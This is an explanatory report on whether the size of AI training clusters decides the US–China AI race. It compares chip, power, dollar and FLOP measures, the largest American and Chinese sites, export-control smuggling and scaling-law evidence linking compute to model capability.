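# Does the size of AI training clusters decide the race between the United States and China?

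## What is the dispute, and how is a cluster measured?

American and Chinese companies develop most of the world's leading AI models, and both need large numbers of specialized chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most sought-after chips. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China, reasoning that a rival with less computing power (compute, for short) will build weaker AI. American AI sites have since grown far larger than any known in China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. It is therefore unclear how much the size of a site matters, and how much harm can result when chips reach China despite the restrictions.

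Two American companies argued over this in spring 2025. On April 30, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a post that supported the Diffusion Rule and called for parts of it to be stricter. The rule was a federal regulation on chip exports worldwide, with China in the strictest of three tiers. Anthropic gave smuggling as one reason for its position. It wrote that China obtained chips through well-organized smuggling, that the chips in known cases were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that some smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps or packed them alongside live lobsters.

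Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, quoted a scornful Nvidia spokesperson who told American firms to innovate "rather than tell tall tales" about heavy, delicate electronics hidden in fake bellies. The spokesperson also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators, and pointed out that China has half of the world's AI researchers. Both companies had money at stake, because tighter controls cut into Nvidia's sales and hamper Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic.

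The story about the fake pregnancy was real but had little to do with AI chips, since the woman was carrying Intel processors, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies*. Later evidence has favored Anthropic's larger claim, that AI chips were being smuggled into China, over Nvidia's dismissal of it. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* recounts the Financial Times's finding in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Nvidia still said it saw no evidence of diversion, the movement of export-controlled chips to China in breach of US rules. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*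 (2026) described this as the first public acknowledgment after long denial. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

So Nvidia no longer disputes that chips leak. Whether the leak matters is harder to say, because the sum in Anthropic's post looks tiny or large depending on the comparison. This paragraph uses $300 million for the post's "hundreds of millions". Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are hyperscalers, the few companies that build data centers on the largest scale. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts their combined capital expenditure (capex) for 2026 at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $210 billion in the third quarter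 alone. At that pace, the four companies spend $300 million in a little over three hours. The same sum is roughly a tenth of one percent of even the smaller total they spent in 2024, about $250 billion.

The same sum is large compared with the cost of training a single model. It buys about 12,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $25,000 each, the average price that the research group Epoch AI derives from sales figures Huang disclosed. If the chips last three years and a training run takes three months, the owner can carry out twelve runs in succession. Each would use up $25 million of hardware, and electricity and salaries would be extra.

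### Chips, clusters, runs and fleets

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts to improve the model's outputs. An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Chips are usually compared with the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in late 2022. Buyers usually install chips in groups. A server commonly holds eight H100s, and Nvidia's newer systems put 72 chips in one rack.

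Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes far more arithmetic than a single chip could do in a lifetime, so developers split the work among many chips. Each chip handles part of the data or holds part of the model, and the chips must exchange results before each adjustment to the model, many thousands of times. If the links between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle. A *training cluster* is a set of AI chips with links fast enough to train one model together, usually on one site.

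A data center is not necessarily a cluster in this sense. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart, even if no network joins them. A ranking of the largest sites therefore lists places that could hold very large clusters, but it does not establish that anyone has trained a model on all of a site's chips at once.

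A *training run* is one pass through the training process. The *final training run* produces the model that a developer releases. It includes reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success. Many experiments come before the final run, and they also need chips, as does *inference*, which means running a finished model for users.

A developer's or country's *fleet* is all the compute it can use for these purposes, on every site, owned or rented. Ownership is a poor guide to who uses the compute. Oracle owns the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute that developers use from the compute they own. A fleet of many medium-sized sites can also be large without containing any large cluster. Much of the argument about China depends on this difference between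 fleet size and cluster size, since a shortage of large clusters and a shortage of chips overall would hurt in different ways.

### Four measures of size

Press reports give the size of AI sites in chips, megawatts, dollars or FLOP, and there is no fixed rate of exchange among them.

Counting chips is the simplest way to measure a cluster, but also the most misleading, because chips differ so much in speed. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, while the H20, which Nvidia weakened so it could legally sell it in China, has about 15%. A million H20s therefore have the same combined peak speed as about 60,000 B200s.

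Power is easier for outsiders to estimate, and Epoch AI does so from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. But "power" may mean the capacity of the computing equipment alone or that of the whole facility, which is 20–50% higher because of cooling and other overhead. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. Chips also differ in how much compute they provide per watt. Amazon's New Carlisle site has a quarter more power for its computing equipment than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824), but Abilene has a quarter more compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that performance per watt in leading clusters rose 1.34-fold a year, so the same power supports more compute in newer ones.

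Dollars are the measure that investors and politicians hear most, and they cover the widest mix of things. The same study put the hardware of xAI's Colossus, the leading cluster of March 2025, at $7 billion, excluding the building. Hyperscaler capex includes land, buildings, power equipment, ordinary servers and, for Amazon, warehouses. A dollar also buys more in some places than in others. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that construction costs about $6 million per megawatt in China, and gives China the advantage on construction because of cheaper labor and faster building.

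FLOP are a different kind of quantity. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a run measures work done, where chips, power and dollars measure the means of doing it. The total is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that peak which goes into useful work, times the duration. Take the 12,000 H100s from above, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Suppose that 40% of the peak is useful and that the run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

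12,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The same chips would need about eight months to reach 10^26 FLOP. A site with a million H100s could do the 90-day job in 26 hours if its owner could put every chip to work on one run, which is hard to do. By this arithmetic, the size of a cluster determines how soon a developer reaches a given total. A developer with a small cluster can reach the same total later, though in a race that delay may be what matters.

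### The H100-equivalent and what it leaves out

To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert the chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* gives the standard definition: a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second, divided by the H100's. "8-bit" means each number takes up eight binary digits, and "dense" excludes the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for calculations that skip zeros. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 such operations per second, and about half as many at 16 bits. By this measure, a B200 counts as 2.5 H100e and an H20 as 0.15.

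H100e is a convenient unit and a fair first approximation for training, but it can be badly wrong for inference because it doesn't account for memory. When a model writes text, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each new word or piece of a word, and it does little arithmetic with each number it fetches. Memory speed therefore often limits how fast the model runs, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. The think tank IFP compares Nvidia's H100 and H200, which contain the same logic die, the part that calculates. The H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while the H200 has six of a more advanced type. The H200 runs models better, even though the two chips are equal in H100e.

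The H20 is the extreme case. Nvidia reduced its arithmetic speed to satisfy American rules but gave it generous memory bandwidth. Although the chip counts as only 0.15 H100e, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that it is arguably better than a full H100 at serving models to users. The price buyers paid is consistent with this. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equal to around 220,000 H100e. That is about $80,000 per H100e, more than three times the price of an H100. The price is an imperfect measure of the chip's worth because Chinese buyers had few legal alternatives, but it would be hard to explain if they wanted only peak arithmetic.

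The measure also leaves out the speed of links between chips. After the export rules of October 2022, Nvidia made the H800 for China, with roughly the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower connections to other chips. ChinaTalk counts the 116,423 H800s that Chinese customers bought as 116,423 H100e, which follows the definition but overstates the capability of any large cluster built from them. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI called computational operations "only half the story" for a similar reason, because a fair comparison also has to include how well hardware moves data.

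A cluster's actual performance also depends on its software and on whether its chips reach their rated speed. These concerns apply mostly to Chinese chips. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how good Huawei's processors and software are, so an H100e figure for a Huawei site reflects the chips' specifications, not necessarily their actual performance.

In November 2026 Epoch AI began to correct the measure by publishing an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that on this index, capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e totals therefore understate the capacity of the newest hardware for this kind of work, as well as that of China's stock of H20s. These errors bias the comparison between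 the two countries in opposite directions, and H100e figures alone cannot show which error is larger.

### From dollars to compute

Most evidence on diversion is in dollars and most evidence on clusters is in H100e, so comparing them requires a conversion rate. The best basis for one is a March 2026 criminal case over servers from the American maker Supermicro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a front company bought about $2.5 billion of these servers, many allegedly for China. Epoch AI estimates that this sum bought some 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, equivalent to about 141,000 H100e. The price was therefore roughly $18,000 per H100e. Independent price reports support a similar rate. A 72-chip rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, costs an estimated $44,000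 to $49,000 per chip. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is $18,000 to $20,000 per H100e.

Whole sites cost more than servers alone because the price includes buildings, cooling, power supply and networks. Estimates range from about $50,000 to $80,000 per H100e. Epoch AI (2025) put the typical cost of an AI data center at $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. Applying that figure to Abilene and New Carlisle gives a rough and somewhat lower estimate of about $28,000 to $55,000 per H100e, depending on the site and its overhead. Nearly all of that range is well above the server price.

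| What the price covers | Dollars per H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip without server | about 25,000 | average selling price, Epoch AI |
| Servers at the maker's price, half B200s | about 18,000 | Supermicro case, Epoch AI |
| Smuggled hardware at Chinese resale prices, mid-2025 | about 23,000 | $1 billion for some 44,000 H100e, Epoch AI |
| H20 chips, legal sales | about 80,000 | almost $18 billion for 220,000 H100e, Epoch AI |
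| Whole American site | about 28,000 to 80,000 | rule of thumb and site estimates above |

It is safer to convert diverted servers and total capex to H100e before comparing them, because a comparison in dollars can mislead. Four hyperscalers are spending $720 billion or more this year, and $2.5 billion is about a third of one percent of that. But $2.5 billion of servers holds 141,000 H100e, while $2.5 billion spent on complete sites yields somewhere between 30,000 and 90,000. The dollar comparison therefore makes the diverted hardware look perhaps two to four times smaller than it is, though the buyer in China still has to find a building and electricity and pay for them separately. Chinese buyers may also pay 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so a report of "$300 million of smuggled chips" can describe quite different quantities, depending on whose price was used.

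### Three meanings of "decisive"

People who call compute decisive may have any of three claims in mind.

One claim is that a large cluster is *necessary*, meaning that nobody can produce a frontier model without a cluster near the size of the largest. A single clear counterexample would refute this, but it would have to be a model that was at the frontier when it came out, not one that matched the best of the previous year.

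A much bolder claim is that size is *sufficient*, so that whoever has the largest cluster wins. Epoch AI ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known site by compute. If size were sufficient, SpaceXAI should have the best models now or soon.

The most modest claim, the *marginal* one, is that more compute noticeably lengthens a lead, other things being equal. No single case can refute it. Testing it requires estimating how many months a given amount of compute adds to the capability lag (the time a rival takes to match the leader), and that number may well differ between a developer that is short of chips and one that has plenty.

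Anthropic and Nvidia talked past each other partly because they switched between these claims. In its full submission to the government, Anthropic wrote that American AI dominance "is contingent on America's continued compute advantage". That is a claim of necessity, though about a nation's total compute rather than any one cluster. The evidence in Anthropic's post, however, supports only the marginal claim. It said that Chinese companies needed two to four times more power for similar results, and that countries with older chips could face training costs ten times higher by 2027. A determined rival can overcome those handicaps by spending more. Nvidia's remark about China's researchers is an argument against sufficiency, since talent also matters. But it doesn't rebut the marginal claim, and Anthropic had not said that compute was sufficient.

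How much a few hundred million dollars of smuggled chips matters also depends on which meaning is used. At the prices above, $300 million buys 12,000 to 17,000 H100e, about 1% of what Colossus 2 holds. On the necessary reading, a frontier model requires a cluster near the largest, so a shipment of that size is close to irrelevant. Anthropic's alarm makes more sense on the marginal reading, or if the documented cases were a small part of a much larger flow.

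## How large are the biggest American and Chinese clusters?

Epoch AI's survey of AI data centers, the main public one, covers 99 sites, and the five largest are all American. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 1.475 million H100e. Epoch AI puts its IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing equipment alone, at 1,246 MW. Winer (*In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, 2026) traces that figure to satellite images from October 28, 2026, when Epoch AI counted three buildings in operation.

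| Site | Compute (H100e) | IT power (MW) | Approximate cost | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | $47 billion | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor, Reflection |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 | $31 billion | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 | $39 billion | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 676 | $26 billion | Meta | Meta |
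| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 | $24 billion | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | $6.4 billion | Huawei | Various |

The costs are the least certain figures in this section. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave a cost of $35.8 billion in August, when the site had 946 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives $12.9 billion for the 340 MW of an older Memphis site, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives $6.4 billion for 170 MW in China. All three work out at about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI seems to multiply power by a standard rate. The table applies that rate to the five American sites. The result for New Carlisle is in line with the $35 billion that Tech Jack Solutions quoted from Epoch AI's data in May, when the site was smaller. The dollar figures therefore add little to the power figures. This matters most for Horinger, where the actual cost could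 be quite different because Huawei makes its own chips and construction is cheaper in China.

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business SpaceX acquired when it bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceXAI shares the site with three other AI companies, Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection, so no developer is known to have 1.475 million H100e to itself at one site. The largest site in the table with only one user is Abilene, where OpenAI has about a million H100e.

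### How fast the record grows

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched in August 2024. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. New Carlisle took the record with 300,000 in June 2025. Fairwater Atlanta, New Carlisle and Prometheus then held it in turn until Colossus 2 passed a million in mid-2026. Colossus 2's October figure of 1.475 million fits the trend, since growing from 100,000 to that size in 26 months means doubling every 6.7 months.

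Power has grown more slowly than compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for the largest site's power at ten months, which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year, against 3.3-fold for compute. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from newer chips that do more work per watt. A country whose chips improve more slowly has to make up the difference with more power and buildings.

The sites now under construction would not sustain this pace. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e at that site in late 2028. If nothing larger opened first, the size of the largest site would double only about every 14 months. A larger site could still open by then, because companies can build a working data center on empty land in under two years. But projects also fall behind schedule. In June, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach a million H100e by October, but in late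 November it put the site at 770,000.

On December 6, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that Colossus 2 would roughly double its record 1,246 MW within about 30 days. Epoch AI projects a smaller increase of about 40%, to 1,776 MW in the first quarter of 2027, according to Winer.

### Horinger and Zhangbei

The best-documented large site in China is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has 81,000 H100e in operation. They put this at about 7% of Colossus 2, which matches the American site's size in August. Using the October figure, Horinger is 5.5% of Colossus 2, which makes the American site 18 times as large. A Google site with about 80,000 H100e held the world record in August 2024, two years before Horinger reached that size.

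On current plans, Horinger will fall further behind the record. Huawei began clearing land in October 2023 and had its first AI building running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. Epoch AI expects a fourth to bring the campus to 104,000 H100e this month, and a fifth to bring it to 141,000 in February 2028. Colossus 1 passed 141,000 in the winter of 2024–25, so Horinger's lag would grow from two years to about three. According to one unconfirmed report, the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings.

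Construction speed alone probably doesn't explain the difference. SpaceXAI took eight months at Colossus 2 to go from cleared land to 278,000 H100e, while Horinger's buildings have each taken about two years to go from shell to full operation. These times are hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's view that China builds faster, unless Huawei is waiting for chips rather than construction. Epoch AI does consider high-bandwidth memory supply Huawei's main constraint for now.

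The size of Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, is less certain. Epoch AI's June data listed it at 130,000 H100e, more than Horinger has today. Globaia's *Datacenter buildout*, which reproduces Epoch AI's data from September, lists 213,211 H20 chips there, equivalent to only 32,000 H100e at 0.15 H100e per chip. Epoch AI probably assumed faster chips in June and then corrected its estimate. The lower figure also fits Cottier and Bye's November search, in which only two Chinese sites, VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu, looked likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

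The figure of 32,000 H100e greatly understates Zhangbei's capacity for running models. If an H20 is worth at least a full H100 for that purpose, as ChinaTalk suggests, Alibaba has the equivalent of more than 200,000 H100s there, though most of this advantage would disappear in training.

### From cooling towers to chips

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a data center's cooling equipment has to be roughly proportional to its computing equipment. Epoch AI's method depends on this relationship, and on much of the cooling equipment being outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it.

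Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images of the Horinger campus's three zones, which contain nearly identical three-story buildings. They counted the cooling units on each building, noted their type and size, and calculated how much heat they could remove. They left out the northern buildings, which had far fewer cooling towers than the rest and so are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. The remaining four buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

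Epoch AI then checked satellite images for signs that the four buildings were running, and found them at three. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the tower fans had colored ghost images, a sign of motion, because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. Epoch AI also scaled capacity down to the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger district, about 76%, which leaves 170 MW.

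Cottier and Bye inferred the number and type of chips from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, because no image shows the chips. They arrived at 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C equals 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs contribute about 80,000 H100e and the 910Bs contribute the small remainder.

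Each step of this estimate could be wrong. Huawei may have installed spare cooling, the occupancy rate describes a whole district, and the rating of the 910C comes from its manufacturer. The campus probably serves many customers, and some of its servers may do ordinary computing. Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, which would make Colossus 2 between 10 and 41 times as large as Horinger. They also note that the site would have used 11% of all 910Cs sold, which is plausible. But the chip count relied on the same sales estimates, so this checks that the numbers are consistent and is only weak evidence that they are right.

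The evidence for Colossus 2 is much better, because SpaceX had to describe the site to investors before its shares went on sale. Its filing lists about 440,000 Nvidia processors in three stages. At roughly 2.5 H100e each, they account for the 1.1 million H100e that Epoch AI reported for June. The filing also allows a test of the cooling method, which gave about 850 MW for June, compared with Epoch AI's final estimate of 946 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

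An error of that size would hardly affect the comparison between the two countries. Misidentifying the chips inside a building can cause a far larger error, as the fourfold revision at Zhangbei suggests, and Chinese sites usually have no investor filing that could be used to correct it.

### Could a larger Chinese site be missing?

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in* (Liang, 2026) counts three Chinese sites among the roughly 60 that Epoch AI covered in July. Those 60 sites accounted for about 27% of the world's AI compute. By mid-September, the survey covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI compute. Because coverage is changing this quickly, a site's absence from the list is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

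China also has many sites that could hold a large cluster. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024, and identifies over 750 exaflops of projected capacity (an exaflop here is 10^18 operations a second). If these are 16-bit operations, the total equals about 750,000 H100s, or some 3,000 per site. Most of the sites are therefore tiny by American standards, but a few could be large. Imported hardware adds to the uncertainty. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, based on its own data, that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, and nobody has published a list of where all of them are.

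A hidden Chinese cluster as large as Colossus 2 would need about 1.9 million 910Cs if it used Huawei's chips, and Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 by the end of March 2026. It would also need over 3 GW of IT power, judging by Horinger, which uses about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2. If it used Nvidia's chips, it would need nearly 600,000 B200s, and more than four-fifths of that 1.5 GW would have to be in one place.

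An undiscovered Chinese site of 200,000 or 300,000 H100e is easier to imagine. Finding one of 300,000 would lower the ratio between the largest American and Chinese sites from 18 to 5. A single discovery could change the ratio this much because it depends on only two sites.

The largest cluster open to a Chinese developer may be outside China. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* reports that ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, is to gain access to about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a local cloud company. These chips amount to 90,000 H100e, slightly more than Horinger has. ByteDance and Alibaba already train their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Epoch AI's June data also include a much larger Malaysian site, DayOne Nusajaya, with 280,000 H100e and no named user.

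### From sites to countries and developers

Epoch AI estimates national totals from customs records and domestic chip production, so it doesn't need to find every data center. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States, about seven times China's share of about 10%, which includes the chips that China makes itself.

Other estimates are close. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Parrack (2026) puts it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and the think tank IFP projects about eight to one in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026). This agreement is perhaps less reassuring than it looks, because analysts in this field often start from the same Epoch AI data.

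Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, which it calls roughly a third of the country's total. That implies China had about 2 million H100e at the end of last year. Colossus 2 alone now has nearly three-quarters as much.

Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates such shares by dividing each chip designer's total sales among buyers. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists the evidence for that division: analysts' estimates, company accounts, capital spending and the survey of large sites.

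These five mostly rent computing capacity to the developers who matter in the race. Anthropic, for example, rents nearly all the capacity listed under its name in the survey. It is the listed user of New Carlisle and of two other Amazon sites, which together had about 380,000 H100e by June. In May it also signed up for all of Colossus 1, which has 276,000 H100e. These sites total almost 1.5 million H100e, not counting Anthropic's share of Colossus 2. Anthropic alone therefore has roughly 18 times the capacity of Horinger, though spread across several sites.

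IFP projects that the top five American developers will have about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese developers, while the United States as a whole will have eight times as much as China. The top five's share of national compute would therefore be about 1.25 times as large in the United States as in China. Chinese compute is spread across more developers, cloud companies and local government projects. This puts a Chinese developer at a greater disadvantage than you would expect from the national totals, unless the government or a merger pools the country's compute.

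### Spending

Chang puts the combined 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $720 billion. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* put their earlier plans at $650 billion. It also says that Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors, plans to spend over $53 billion on AI across three years. That is about $18 billion a year, compared with an average of about $180 billion for each of the four American companies.

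*The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, an opinion piece in DC Journal, quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese cloud companies would raise their capex by 65% in 2025 and together invest $70 billion. The American total for 2026 is about ten times as large, but the comparison is unfair to China because its figure is a year older. If Chinese capex grew by another 65% in 2026, it would reach about $115 billion, and the ratio would be closer to six to one.

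American companies can keep this up partly because they earn more from their customers. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But in June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of the four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings.

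### Why the ratios differ

| What is compared | United States to China | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known site | 18 to 1 (range 10 to 41) | Colossus 2 and Horinger, autumn 2026 |
| Top five developers | about 10 to 1 | IFP's projection |
| Country | 7 to 1 up to 9 to 1 | compute since 2022, and other national estimates |
| Annual capex | about 6 to 1 up to 10 to 1 | four American companies in 2026; Chinese cloud companies in 2025, or with assumed growth |

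Colossus 2 has about 18 times the compute of Horinger, because it has about 7.3 times the power and gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. The difference in compute per megawatt is smaller in the national totals, because much of China's stock consists of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally or obtained through smugglers. Most of these chips are outside Horinger, many of them at sites too small for the ranking.

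The national ratio also includes everything installed since 2022, and for part of that time Chinese companies could still buy chips such as the H800 that were nearly as fast as the best American ones. Capex better reflects what each side is adding now, but it is a worse measure of compute. American companies' totals cover much besides AI hardware, and some of the money goes to sites in other countries. Chinese companies often get fewer H100e per dollar, as they did with the H20. If they still do, a six-to-one spending ratio would mean that American companies add more than six times as much compute.

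The first row is the relevant one for the claim that a large cluster is necessary, and it relies heavily on one well-studied campus in Inner Mongolia. The developers' ratio is better for the marginal claim, because a developer can spread experiments and users over many sites.

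## How much capability does more training compute buy?

The leading American developers have about ten times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, but each additional unit of compute improves a model less than the last. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same quality with less compute. How much a tenfold advantage matters therefore depends on how quickly the gains from extra compute shrink and how quickly methods improve.

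### Scaling laws

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, the first stage of training. The training program splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model to better predict each next token. *Loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

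A simple formula gives the approximate compute for pretraining:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, the model uses each parameter, or weight, in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation.

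In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish found that loss falls smoothly as a power of compute. Both men later co-founded Anthropic. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used, and that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in step. Both papers are now history, because the models they measured are tiny by current standards, but the shape of the curve has held up. Epoch AI researchers later corrected the constants in DeepMind's formula, which then reads:

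loss ≈ 1.82 + 482 / parameters^0.348 + 2,085 / tokens^0.366

The 1.82 is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. A tenfold increase in compute allows about 3.16 times as many of each, with these results:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
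|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor. The second increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the first and lowers the loss by less. So the ratio between two developers' compute matters much more than the absolute difference. An extra 10,000 chips would double the compute of a developer that has 10,000, but would add only 1% at a site with a million.

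### Why a lower loss is not the same as more skill

In the table, ten times the compute lowers the loss by less than 3%. Even a reduction this small can matter, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Most tokens are easy to predict, and the improvement can be concentrated in the few that require a fact or a correct deduction. Small improvements also add up over long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes a 100-step task without an error 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that rises to 61%.

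*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared models' training compute with their practical skill, measured by how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It found that models with ten times the training compute could handle tasks about five times as long. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 but can handle much longer tasks, so part of the fivefold gain came from better methods. The data don't allow anyone to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute.

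Reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, loosens the connection further. Outsiders could only guess by how much until late 2026, when two companies published figures they had long kept secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models on November 22. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on December 4 with Anthropic's. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number:

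| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different texts, so 0.279 and 0.904 can't be compared. Within each company, lower loss did not consistently go with higher scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built mainly by scaling up pretraining, had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

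Loss can also fall quickly without an equal jump in measured capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The estimate is rough, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives METR's range as four to ten times. Capability indexes show no comparable acceleration. METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they use a larger number of output tokens, which would affect benchmark scores but not loss (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). For now, nobody can calculate how much capability a model gains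 from a given drop in loss.

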